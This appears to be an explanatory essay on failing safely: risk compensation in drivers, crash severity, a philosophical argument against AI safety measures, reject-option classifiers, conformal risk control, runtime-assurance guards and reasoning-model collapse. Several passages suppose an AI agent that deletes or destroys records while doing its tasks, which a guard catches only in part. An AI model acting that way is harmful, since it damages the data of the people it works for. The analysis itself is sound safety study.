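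The economist Sam Peltzman made this idea famous with *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), which found evidence that American drivers had taken more risks since car safety rules came in. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, describes Peltzman as claiming that additional deaths outside the car cancelled out the benefit to the people inside. Peltzman relied on national trends in deaths, which many other things could have influenced. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also found some compensation in trends over time, but the direct benefit of the safety devices seemed much larger.

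*An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) followed individual drivers instead, matching a survey of 1,307 drivers in Washington State with official accident records for 1992 to 1996. In that period, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with antilock brakes. Cautious drivers were more likely to buy these features, so a simple comparison would have overstated the devices' benefits. After correcting for this, the researchers found no significant effect of either device on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips.

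The data support that conclusion only weakly. The sample contained 646 accidents, but only 16 caused an evident injury or worse. Engineers had estimated that early airbags would cut the probability of injury by 20%, and a study with so few injuries could easily miss a benefit of that size. Winston and colleagues also had no measurements of how fast people drove, so they could only propose faster driving as an explanation for the result.

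By contrast, larger studies of seat belt laws found little evidence that belted drivers take more risks. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, found no significant support for this risk compensation, and found that belts reduced deaths, although by less than the government had estimated. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the analysis with 22 more years of data. Laws that let the police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles. If belted drivers had become much more reckless, deaths among pedestrians and cyclists should have risen, but most estimates showed no such effect. However, when the researchers gave populous states more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths among people outside vehicles after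 states tightened an existing law.

Evidence of compensation is clearer in motor racing. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites a study of the American racing series NASCAR, which made drivers wear a head and neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but the number of accidents per race went up. The drivers offset only part of the added protection by driving less safely, but they offset more of it than commuters do, possibly because they gain more from a small increase in speed.

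Companies can respond to a guard in a similar way. If a guard catches 99% of an agent's destructive actions and the company then runs 100 times as many tasks, it gets more work done, but its records are no safer than before. The company could also let the agent handle more valuable records, so each remaining failure does more harm. The research on drivers suggests that some of this will happen, but gives little reason to expect that people will always cancel out the whole benefit of a safety measure.

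### How severe human failures are

Official statistics show a large group of road crashes that are neither harmless nor catastrophic, so people who take risks can also fail in ways between those extremes. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026), from the US government's road safety agency, counts crashes reported to the police. The National Safety Council, a nonprofit, also estimates the number of unreported crashes, and it defines injuries and deaths somewhat differently.

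| Worst result of the crash | Police-reported crashes (NHTSA) | Share | Crashes including unreported ones (National Safety Council) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 36,297 | 0.6% | 39,600 | 0.3% |
| Injury | 1,676,700 | 27.1% | 3,400,000 | 26% |
| Damage to property only | 4,467,244 | 72.3% | 9,700,000 (includes minor injuries) | 74% |

Even a crash without injuries leaves someone to pay for the damage to the car. If we still count all such crashes as safe, more than a quarter of the crashes fall between the claim's two outcomes, because they hurt someone without killing anyone. These injuries range from bruises to permanent disability. The table also leaves out the many driving mistakes that never lead to a crash. Including them would make harmless outcomes far more common, but it wouldn't remove the injuries in the middle.

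The figures also suggest that most people who keep driving will have several accidents but never a fatal one, unlike the driver in the story who takes risks until one ends badly. About one in 200 drivers involved in police-reported crashes was in a fatal one. The average driver has six crashes in a lifetime, so the chance of ever being in a fatal crash is about 3%. This estimate is rough because the crash rate is decades older than the data on severity.

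Speed makes crashes worse. NHTSA attributes 29% of road deaths in 2024 to crashes involving speeding. A driver can therefore affect both how often crashes happen and how severe they are.

The unroped climber is a better example of someone with only two likely outcomes. High on a cliff, a climber who slips usually either recovers or dies. With a rope, the same slip may end in a short fall and a few bruises. The climber is just as likely to slip with a rope, so the difference comes from the equipment. The comparison shows that some activities have two very different outcomes, but it doesn't show that every fallible person or model must be in that position.

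### The climber who is certain to fall

Cappelen and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the journal *Philosophical Studies* in 2025, use their climber who asks for chalk to make a different point. Their argument about AI makes three assumptions:

1. A serious AI failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the result to be.
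3. Safety measures raise the level of power that we should expect AI to have reached when it first fails.

If we should also avoid doing what we expect to make things worse, it follows that we should not take those safety measures.

The second and third assumptions concern averages, so the argument allows for luck. Cappelen and colleagues imagine spikes and pillows scattered on the ground below the climber. A high fall onto a pillow might do less damage than a low fall onto a spike, but higher falls are still worse on average. They also exempt many ordinary precautions. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make the instruments more dangerous later. The argument applies only to measures that help a system become more powerful before it fails.

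This argument depends on the failure being certain. Suppose an AI failure would do 1 unit of harm today, and that the harm doubles every year. Without a safety measure, the failure comes in three years and does 8 units of harm. With the measure, it comes in six years and does 64. But the measure may still be worth taking if it also creates some chance that the failure never happens. If the chance of failure falls below one in eight, the expected harm is less than the 8 units expected without the measure.

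Cappelen and colleagues group the possible replies under three names. *Optimism* denies that failure is certain. They point out that making disasters rarer is not enough, because a longer wait gives AI more time to become powerful. Safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows. They see three obstacles:

- **Bottlenecking:** every safety measure depends on people and devices that sometimes fail.
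- **The Perfection Barrier:** each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last. A dart player who can hit the board may find a bullseye a tenth of its size more than ten times as hard to hit.
- **Equilibrium Fluctuation:** even if AI strengthens safety and danger equally, their balance will vary by chance. Danger will sometimes get ahead, and the later this first happens, the worse the result.

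These obstacles are reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect. They don't show that a failure with at least 10,000 deaths is certain, because the yearly risk may still fall fast enough to keep the total chance small. Whether it will is an empirical question that can't be settled by the dartboard comparison.

*Mitigation* means accepting that a failure will happen and trying to limit the damage, like putting a net under the climber. Fail-safe design is a form of mitigation. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the people and devices that limit damage are also fallible, and that undoing harm is harder than causing it. Anyone can make ripples in a pond by throwing a stone, but smoothing the water again takes great precision. They add that mitigation can be harmful if it makes the time of failure more variable. In the example where harm doubles each year, a failure in year four does 16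 units of harm. If the failure is equally likely to come in year two or year six, the expected harm is 34 units, even though the average wait is the same.

The comparison with ripples fits attempts to repair damage better than it fits fail-safe design. When a train breaks in two, its brakes use a simple mechanism to stop both halves before they hit anything, rather than to repair the train. Cappelen and colleagues concede a related point about handles fixed to the rock, which would help the climber get higher but which she could also grab as she fell. Climbing with handles might therefore be a good idea, even though any fall would start from higher up. A measure like this breaks the link between power and harm in the second assumption.

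*Holism* is the objection that a safety measure shouldn't be judged only by its effect on the first failure. In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack much larger, but is obviously right because it saves 2,000 lives. Cappelen and colleagues answer that real cases are less clear, since an attack on the village might have led the town to protect itself. They agree that such cases have to be judged by all the consequences.

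Other holists hope that a serious failure would teach people to prevent the next one, or that the benefits of AI would outweigh its disasters. Cappelen and colleagues doubt both. They answer the first hope by arguing that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too. But they admit they have no decisive argument against the possibility that people might respond to a large first failure by giving up climbing altogether.

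Their own advice has a problem too, because it depends on what happens after a fall. Letting the climber fall from four feet helps only if she then stays on the ground. If she gets up and starts again, she has broken a few bones and can still fall from the top. Withholding safety measures from AI likewise helps only if an early failure stops or slows its development. The research on near misses suggests people may learn little from them, although a disaster with 10,000 deaths would be much harder to dismiss.

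The argument also does not apply to proposals to halt AI development. Calling the climber down is a safety measure that does not help her get higher, so the third assumption is false of it. Many of the people most worried about AI want this kind of measure. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their argument might support a ban on some kinds of AI research. *AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, examines four ways humanity might survive, and in two of them something stops AI from becoming more powerful. The climber argument therefore counts only against safety measures that let development continue and neither prevent the failure nor sufficiently reduce its harm.

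### Where the comparison breaks down

Drivers make different mistakes at different times. If a million drivers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of crashing on a given day, and their risks are independent, about 100 crash every day. If a million cars instead all run the same AI model, and it has a flaw that appears only in conditions that occur on one day in 10,000, the average number of crashes could be the same. But there might be none for 27 years and then a million in one day, so a long record without crashes would not show that the cars were safe.

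Identical behaviour can also make a small disturbance grow. Science Serving Society describes a simulation of identical cars that follow one another 40 feet apart. The first car briefly slows down, and each car behind it gets closer to the one in front, until the eighth hits the seventh. One driver who leaves a larger gap can absorb the disturbance and prevent the crash. A line of human drivers may include such a driver by chance, but identical models would all leave the same gap.

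Using many copies of a model also has an advantage, because engineers can pool the copies' experience. One driver needs decades to learn much about their own crash rate, while 10,000 cars with the same model collect 10,000 car-years of evidence in one year. Engineers can therefore measure risks that no individual driver could notice, as long as the model and the conditions stay much the same. They can also correct a mistake in every copy, whereas a driver who learns from a crash does little to improve anyone else's driving.

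Developers can also withdraw a model that behaves badly, and can often replace it with an earlier version, an option that a climber halfway up a cliff doesn't have. Being able to do this makes it easier to recover from a small failure, provided that someone notices the failure and acts on it. It doesn't undo serious harm the model has already done, such as deleting records or causing a patient's death. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), other people can keep running copies after the developer withdraws it.

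Finally, a driver who crashes may get hurt, which is a reason to slow down. The calculation about speeding and airbags depended on that risk, but a model has no body to protect. The harm an action would cause affects a model's choice only if its designers have accounted for that harm in its training or instructions. If they reward an agent for finishing tasks quickly and attach no penalty to deleting records, the agent has no reason to avoid deleting them.

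Designers can set an AI system's penalty for causing harm much more freely than they could change a driver's fear of injury. They can penalize a mistake that kills a pedestrian as heavily as one that kills a passenger, even though a selfish driver wouldn't weigh the two equally. They can also penalize a dangerous guess more than a request for help, while a human driver may be too proud to ask. But they have to estimate in advance how large the penalty should be, and if they set it too low, the model may take risks that a frightened person would refuse.

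## Mathematical results on stopping in time

If designers penalize wrong answers more heavily than requests for help, mathematics can show, in simple cases, exactly how sure a model should be before it answers. It can also show when a car has to brake to stop before it hits something. These results are certain as long as their assumptions hold, so their practical value depends on how often the assumptions are true.

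### When to refer a case

Suppose a hospital assigns a loss of 100 to a wrong answer about a scan, 5 to a referral to a radiologist, and 0 to a right answer. If the model is right with probability *p*, the average loss from answering is 100 × (1 − *p*), which equals 5 when *p* is 95% and is lower when *p* is higher. The model should therefore answer when *p* is at least 95% and refer every other scan.

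Engineers call this *Chow's rule*, after Chow (1970), who analysed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) give the general form in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*. The system finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and gives it only if that loss is below the loss from a referral.

The general form is useful when some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 for a missed tumour, 20 for a false alarm and still 5 for a referral. The model should then file a scan as clear only if the probability of a tumour is below 0.5%, report a tumour only if the probability is above 75%, and refer everything in between. Ordinary training treats all errors alike, but a hospital can use this rule to account for severity without retraining the model.

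The rule doesn't need exact probabilities, because an error in the model's confidence matters only if it puts a case on the wrong side of the threshold. If a referral is a fifth as bad as a wrong answer, the threshold is 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it then makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%.

Overconfidence can do that. Suppose the model reports 97% confidence on a group of scans but is right on only 80% of them. Based on the reported confidence, each answer costs 3 on average, less than the 5 for a referral, so the model answers. The true average cost is 20. On 1,000 such scans the hospital loses 20,000, when sending them all to the radiologist would have cost 5,000.

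Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, stress that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. If a model is overconfident about one class and underconfident about another, there may be no single threshold that picks out the right cases to refer, so they suggest a separate threshold for each class. They tested this on images of farmland near Feltwell, England, with a model that had to distinguish between sugar beet, potatoes, carrots, stubble and bare soil. Separate thresholds gave more accurate answers than a single threshold at the same rate of referral. However, they chose the thresholds on the same data they used to measure accuracy, which favours the method with more thresholds to adjust.

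### Coverage and risk

The share of cases a model answers is its *coverage*, and its average loss on those cases is its *selective risk*. Suppose a calibrated model reads 1,000 scans. It is 99% confident about 800 of them, 90% confident about 150 and 60% confident about 50. With the original costs of 100 for a wrong answer and 5 for a referral, the hospital can expect these results:

| What the hospital refers | Coverage | Wrong answers | Selective risk | Total cost |
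|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 43 | 4.3% | 4,300 |
| The 50 least certain scans | 95% | 23 | 2.4% | 2,550 |
| The 200 scans below 95% confidence | 80% | 8 | 1% | 1,800 |
| Everything | 0% | 0 | – | 5,000 |

Chow's rule minimizes the loss, but eight patients still get a wrong answer. A system that abstained often enough to avoid the last errors would give almost no answers.

Many hospitals would struggle to measure a radiologist's time and a patient's life in the same units. They could instead set a limit on selective risk and have the model answer as many cases as that limit allows, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form in all three versions of the problem. The model answers cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, and may have to choose at random among cases exactly at the threshold.

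But a limit on average risk can allow large risks to individuals. If the hospital in the table accepts a selective risk of 2.5%, it can let the model answer the 150 scans about which it is 90% confident, because the 800 easy scans bring the average down to 2.4%. Each of those 150 patients faces a 10% chance of a wrong answer. A hospital that wants to protect every patient has to limit the risk of each answer as well as the average.

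How good this trade can be depends on how well the model ranks its own answers. The model in the table is right on 957 of the 1,000 scans, so a perfect ranking would let it answer those 957 and refer exactly the 43 it gets wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between real models and this ideal to five sources:

- cases where the input doesn't determine the answer
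- a model too simple to learn the right pattern
- confidence scores that put cases in the wrong order
- too little data to set the threshold accurately
- imperfect training and distribution shift.

Recalibration often has limited benefits. If the hospital learns that "97%" means 80% and corrects the number, it will refer those scans under Chow's rule, which saves a lot of money. But the correction doesn't show which 80 of every 100 answers were right. Most recalibration methods keep the cases in the same order of confidence, so at a given coverage the model answers the same cases as before. In Rabanser and Papernot's experiments on small photographs, averaging five separately trained networks improved the ranking more than rescaling one network's confidence did.

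Even a perfect ranking of cases cannot reduce referrals below a certain minimum. If a model is wrong on 24% of cases and the target error rate among its answers is 10%, it has to refer at least 15.6% of cases, even if it would have got every referred case wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, that leaves 84 errors among 844 answers. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the general formula for this minimum, (*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*), where *μ* is the model's error rate and *α* is the target. For a model that is wrong on 42% of cases, with the same target, the minimum rises to 35.6%. Developers can calculate the minimum before they build anything, and may find that the referrals would overwhelm the people who have to handle them.

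### What conformal risk control guarantees

Chow's rule relies on the model's probabilities. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) introduces a method that instead sets the threshold from a sample of past cases. The method's guarantee holds even if the probabilities are badly wrong.

Suppose a hospital wants the model to give a wrong answer on at most 1% of all scans. It collects 999 scans that have known diagnoses and weren't used in training. It then picks the lowest threshold for which the model would have answered at most nine of these scans wrongly, both at that threshold and at every higher one. The limit is nine because the method counts the next scan as an error, which gives (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%.

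In general, the method picks the least cautious setting for which

(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₙ + *B*)/(*n* + 1) ≤ *α*,

where *L*₁ to *L*ₙ are the losses on the *n* past cases at that setting, *B* is the largest possible loss and *α* is the target.

To prove this, suppose the hospital already knew the next patient's diagnosis and could choose the lowest threshold that gave at most 10 wrong answers among all 1,000 scans. If the new scan is equally likely to be any of the 1,000, the chance that the model answers it wrongly is at most 10 in 1,000. The real method counts the new scan as a wrong answer, so its threshold is at least as high and the risk is no greater. This argument holds however the model works, though the hospital refers more scans if the model is poor.

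The proof requires more than a resemblance between old and new cases. Greater caution must also never increase the loss, and the most cautious setting must meet the target in every case. A hospital that can refer every scan meets both of these conditions if referrals are harmless. The guarantee therefore depends on a safe state that already exists.

The first condition also determines what the hospital can measure. Raising the threshold cannot increase wrong answers as a share of all scans, but it can increase them as a share of the scans the model answers. Suppose a model answers ten scans and its only error is its most confident answer. Raising the threshold removes the nine right answers first, so the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 100% before the error is removed. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their method can miss its target by almost any amount when more caution can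 increase the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives a weaker guarantee for such cases, with an extra error term that shrinks as the sample grows.

Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that marks polyps, growths that can turn into cancer, in pictures of the gut. They wanted the model to miss at most 10% of the polyp pixels on average. They used 1,000 pictures to choose the setting and a separate 781 to check it. They repeated this with 1,000 random splits of the data, and the model missed 9.87% of the polyp pixels on average.

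This is close to the target, but the guarantee covers only the loss the designers specified, which is measured in pixels rather than patients. A model that misses the edge of every polyp could score the same as one that misses every tenth polyp completely. A doctor would probably still notice a polyp with a badly drawn edge, but a polyp the model missed completely might stay in the patient.

It is also an average over many possible samples of past cases. In the polyp test, the results typically differed from the average by about one percentage point, so some splits must have missed more than 10%. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) notes that the method does not guarantee the result for any particular sample, and a hospital has only one sample. Kotte uses stricter methods that limit the chance of an unlucky sample to 10%. With demanding targets, the best of these methods could approve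 only 80 of the 716 combinations of model, task, confidence score and target that Kotte tried.

The assumption most likely to fail is that new cases resemble the old ones. Formally, the past cases and the new one must be *exchangeable*, meaning every order of them is equally likely. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the next scan is no longer equally likely to be any of the 1,000.

*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* shows that if changing the scanner alters the probability of every event by at most *d*, the limit on wrong answers rises from *α* to at most *α* + *d*. With a target of 1% and a *d* of four percentage points, up to 5% of scans could get a wrong answer. To use this result, the hospital would have to know *d*, which also covers changes in how scans relate to diagnoses.

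In Kotte's tests on language models, a fixed threshold violated the target in 14 of 16 moves to a different dataset. Adjusting the threshold whenever the outcome of an answer became known cut violations from 60% to 4% when the data changed gradually, but did no better than a fixed threshold in the 16 abrupt moves. This method would also work poorly in a hospital, where years can pass before anyone learns that a scan contained a tumour.

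### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

A hospital could try to protect itself by referring any scan that looks unfamiliar, but the model's confidence is a poor guide to which scans are unfamiliar. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that classifiers are usually least confident near the border between two answers. That makes sense where there are many training examples on both sides. Where there are none, the border's position is little more than a guess, and a scan far from it can get a high confidence score for no good reason. They recommend that a person always examine cases with a rare combination of features.

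A separate detector could look for such cases, but any detector has limits. Suppose the new scanner changes the probability of any set of images by at most 10 percentage points. The images that a detector flags are one such set, so it can flag new images at most 10 points more often than old ones. Any detector that raises a false alarm on 1% of familiar images can therefore catch at most 11% of those from the new scanner.

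This limit applies to images examined one at a time. A detector that compares 1,000 new images with 1,000 old ones can pick up a small difference in average brightness that no single image reveals, but by then the hospital has handled 1,000 patients.

No one can guarantee in advance how many unfamiliar inputs a detector will catch. Designers can control false alarms because they have familiar inputs to test the detector on. But every useful detector accepts some inputs as familiar, and a future change might produce only unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts. Any guarantee about the detection rate therefore has to assume something about the unfamiliar inputs.

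Sometimes the correct answer changes even though the inputs don't. If a new disease leaves marks that look exactly like old scars, the images look familiar but the correct diagnosis is different. A detector that uses only the images can't detect this change, so the hospital has to rely on later test results or on doctors who see the patients.

If the right answer to each input stays the same, a shift in the inputs that is hard to detect can't add much to the error rate. A shift affecting 0.1% of the inputs adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the rate of wrong answers. That may be acceptable for ordinary mistakes, but it could make a one-in-100,000 catastrophe about 100 times more likely.

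Referral also takes time. Varshney and Alemzadeh list four ways to make a system safe: removing the hazard, leaving a safety margin, adding procedures such as audits and training, and making the system "safe fail", their term for fail-safe. They count abstention as a way for a learned model to fail safely, but only if a person has time to take over. When a system has only milliseconds to react, they see no option except something like the dead man's switch on a train, which stops the train if the driver lets go.

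### A guard with a simple fallback

For fast-moving machines, engineers can use a design called *runtime assurance*, or the *Simplex architecture*. It combines a learned controller that nobody has to trust with a monitor and a simple fallback that engineers have verified. In a self-driving car, the fallback might be to brake in a straight line. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

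1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as keeping the current speed.
2. The monitor works out every situation the car could be in after that action, allowing for errors in its measurements.
3. If the fallback could still stop the car safely from all of these situations, the action goes ahead.
4. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately.

The monitor acts before the car is in danger. It checks whether the car could still be stopped after the proposed action. If it checked only whether the action would cause a crash, it might detect the danger too late to brake.

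This allows a proof by induction. Suppose the fallback can stop the car in time when the car starts. The monitor allows an action only if the fallback will still be able to do so afterwards, and otherwise the fallback stops the car. So the fallback can always stop the car in time, no matter what the learned controller does. With a useless controller, the car would stop constantly but would not crash.

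The chance of catastrophe therefore depends on the monitor, the fallback, the brakes, the sensors and the assumptions about the road. It no longer depends on the model's error rate, as it did in the calculations about an agent that destroys records. This change helps only if engineers can trust these components and assumptions more than the model.

Engineers can't show that a system has a very low failure rate through testing alone. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that if a system has run for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it runs for another *n* hours without failing is only about 50%. To show a rate of one failure per billion hours this way, engineers would have to test for about 115,000 years. They can do much better if they understand the design. If they are already 95% sure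 that the system contains no faults, *n* hours without a failure are good evidence for another 10*n*. A simple fallback is small enough for engineers to understand this well, but a large neural network is not.

Some tasks suit this design well. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a certain block of airspace. Ordinary navigation equipment can locate the aircraft, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back at the boundary, so neither needs a learned model. Designers can also change the task to make a simple guard possible, for example by running a driverless shuttle bus on its own fenced track so that it doesn't have to recognise pedestrians.

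A car in city traffic is harder to guard because the monitor needs information about what is on the road. If that information comes from the same learned model that steers the car, the monitor can't protect a pedestrian the model failed to detect, even if it correctly calculates the braking distance to other objects.

### When does a car have to brake?

The distance a car needs to stop is

*vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

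where *v* is its speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the rate at which it slows down. At 20 metres per second, or 72 km/h, with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the car travels 10 metres before the brakes act and about 33 metres while braking. It needs 43 metres in total, so a sensor that sees only 40 metres ahead is not good enough.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Speed on hitting an obstacle first seen at 40 m |
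|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 26 m | no collision |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 43 m | 6 m/s (23 km/h) |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 65 m | 17 m/s (62 km/h) |

With this sensor, the monitor has to keep the car below about 19 m/s before any obstacle appears, because above that speed even a perfect brake can't guarantee that the car will stop in time. At 15 m/s, the monitor can let the car travel almost 14 metres after an obstacle comes into view before it has to brake, which gives the learned controller nearly a second to find a gentler solution.

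The guarantee also depends on the road. If ice reduces braking to 2 m/s², a car at 15 m/s needs 64 metres to stop, and the safe speed drops to about 12 m/s. A monitor that still uses the dry-road figure would let the car go too fast, even though its calculations would look correct.

When the guarantee narrowly fails, the fallback can still make a crash less severe, which is a form of graceful degradation. A car that starts at 20 m/s hits the obstacle at about a third of its original speed, with a tenth of its original energy. That could still badly injure a pedestrian, but it is much less dangerous than hitting them at full speed.

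Emergency braking systems in ordinary cars are guards of this kind. In *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, also from 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers can give strong assurance for such a system within a narrow range of conditions, such as frontal collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. But the system can brake when there is no danger, or brake hard when slowing down earlier would have been enough. It doesn't help with other kinds of accident, and a sudden stop can cause a rear-end collision.

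They suggest adding a layer between the learned controller and the emergency brake to make such stops rarer. For example, the controller might classify an object ahead as a cardboard box and plan to drive over it. The emergency brake, which can't identify objects, would stop the car at the last moment. A second learned system that treats every unidentified object as a possible danger could change lanes well before that. Nobody would have to prove that this layer always works, because the emergency brake would still stop the car if the layer failed.

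### Checks with the same blind spots

Adding layers of checks can reduce risk a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how much their misses overlap. If two checks each miss 1% of dangerous situations and their misses are independent, both miss 0.01%. If they miss exactly the same situations, both miss 1%, so the second adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is the share the first misses multiplied by the chance that the second misses a situation that the first missed.

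This can go wrong even if the two checks share no parts. Suppose 2% of dangerous situations happen in thick fog. Each check misses half of those and catches everything else, so each misses 1% overall. Even if the checks fail independently of each other in the fog, both miss a quarter of the foggy situations, or 0.5% of all dangerous situations.

| How the misses are related | Missed by both, per million dangerous situations |
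|---|---|
| Independent | 100 |
| The second misses a tenth of what the first misses | 1,000 |
| Both miss a quarter of the foggy situations | 5,000 |
| Both miss the same situations | 10,000 |

An engineer who tests each check separately would measure a 1% miss rate in all four rows. Only testing both checks on the same situations could tell the rows apart. By the same rule of thumb as for safe car trips, showing that both checks miss the same situation less than 0.01% of the time would take about 30,000 dangerous situations, with at least one check working in each.

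This quickly becomes impractical for safer systems, and Bloomfield and Rushby see no feasible way to confirm that two checks fail independently. They also doubt that checks do fail independently, because some situations are hard for any system to interpret. Engineers keep finding new situations of this kind as they examine more of them. Different sensors and separately trained models are still worth having, and engineers can gather some evidence that their failures differ. But engineers shouldn't simply multiply the two failure rates.

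### Proving that the remaining risk is small

It is usually infeasible to prove that a robot or car will be safe in every situation in a complicated environment. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) proposes the more modest aim of proving that the probability of failure is below an agreed limit. Aviation already uses limits of this kind, such as one failure in a billion flight hours.

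They divide all possible situations into two groups. In the first, engineers prove that the system never fails. A braking guard could provide this for a car on a dry road with a clear view. For everything else, engineers run simulations and estimate how often the system fails. A simulation can be wrong, so they add three allowances to the measured failure rate:

- one for chance, because they can run only so many simulations
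- one for differences between the simulated system and the real one
- one for differences between the simulated surroundings and the real world.

If the failure rate in simulation plus the allowances is below the limit, the system meets the limit. Suppose the limit is 10 failures per million trips and a car fails on 2 per million in simulation. Adding allowances of 1, 3 and 5 per million brings the total to 11, so the proof fails. A better model of traffic that cuts the last allowance from 5 to 3 would lower the total to 9. The car would be no safer, but its makers could now prove that it meets the limit.

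The allowance for the surroundings is the hardest to justify, because engineers must bound the effect of situations that their simulation may not contain. Conformal risk control has the same problem when new cases may not resemble the old ones. He and colleagues offer their proposal as a roadmap, with possible ways to estimate each allowance, so it isn't yet a proof for any working car.

Their approach gives a precise alternative to the two-outcome claim. A system can have a known chance of failing that is above zero but small enough to accept, and engineers can lower the limit as they improve the system. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a related bound on the probability of harm for more capable AI. However, the simplest version of He and colleagues' calculation counts every failure equally, so a limit on crashes counts a scratched bumper the same as a death unless engineers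 weight each failure by the harm it does.

### Four conditions for failing safely

Abstention and guards look very different, but they make errors harmless under the same four conditions.

The first is that *a safe state exists*. For a car, this is usually standing still, although a car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway may be in more danger than one that keeps moving. For a model that reads hospital scans, it is referral to a radiologist who can read the scan better than the model. If the radiologist makes the same mistake, the referral causes delay without protecting anyone.

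The system must also reach the safe state in time. For a car, this depends on the braking distance, but a referred scan can also be read too late. If a model refers 200 scans a day and the radiologists can read only 150, the backlog grows by 50 scans a day and reaches 1,000 after 20 days. In Chow's rule, every referral had a fixed penalty of 5, but the penalty rises as patients wait longer. The hospital would then have to hire more radiologists or let the model handle scans on which it has lower confidence.

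The third condition is that *the trigger does not depend on the part that failed*. Abstention often violates this, because the same network that misreads a scan also calculates its confidence in the answer. Conformal risk control corrects the threshold from outside the network, but it still uses the network's scores to decide which scans to refer. A radar that triggers the brakes meets the condition better because it can still work when a camera fails, but not when a power cut disables both.

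Finally, *the designers must have specified the hazard*. A guard against frontal collisions does not protect a cyclist approaching from the side, and a system can meet a threshold based on missed pixels while still missing a polyp. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this condition much easier to meet for a system with one purpose than for a general language model, which people may use for tasks its developers never thought of. Narrowing the purpose can remove some hazards. For example, users of a medical advice service don't need to be able to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons.

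## Experiments on how models fail

Abstention protects people only if a model's confidence falls when its answers get worse, and a second model is a useful check only if it makes different mistakes from the first. No one can prove either condition for a real model, so researchers have experimented by making tasks harder in small steps, removing facts that a question needs, running the same task several times, and letting AI agents see one another's work.

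### Gradual and sudden declines

In image-corruption tests, researchers blur photographs or add noise, snow or fog at several strengths, and measure a model's accuracy at each strength. Accuracy usually falls gradually as the corruption gets stronger. But the model gets each picture either right or wrong, so its result on a single picture changes abruptly. The average still declines gradually if these changes happen at different strengths for different pictures.

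An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed to cause an error. In a 2014 example, a change too small for people to see made a network label a picture of a panda as a gibbon with 99% confidence. Random noise of the same size would rarely do this, so a model can pass every corruption test and still be easy to attack.

The 99% confidence matters as much as the wrong label, because a hospital or factory would normally accept such a confident answer without checking it. Dymond describes a measure called the E99 error, which is the share of wrong answers among those the model gives with at least 99% confidence. A model whose accuracy drops from 95% to 70% on foggy pictures has degraded gracefully if its E99 error stays near zero, since a person can check the answers below 99% confidence.

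The performance of language models can also drop suddenly. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested *reasoning models*, which are language models trained to write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. They gave the models four kinds of puzzle that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight.

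"The Illusion of Thinking" tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of increasing size. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move. Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew, then fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, this drop began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the algorithm in the prompt, so that they only had to carry it out, made almost no difference.

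### What caused the collapse?

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the test design had caused much of the collapse. In one puzzle, pairs of people had to cross a river in a boat that held three. This is impossible with six or more pairs, but the test counted every attempt as a failure, even if the model had worked out that there was no solution. Lawsen also argued that models cut their answers short to avoid writing out thousands of moves. When he asked for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always succeeded, although he ran only a few trials.

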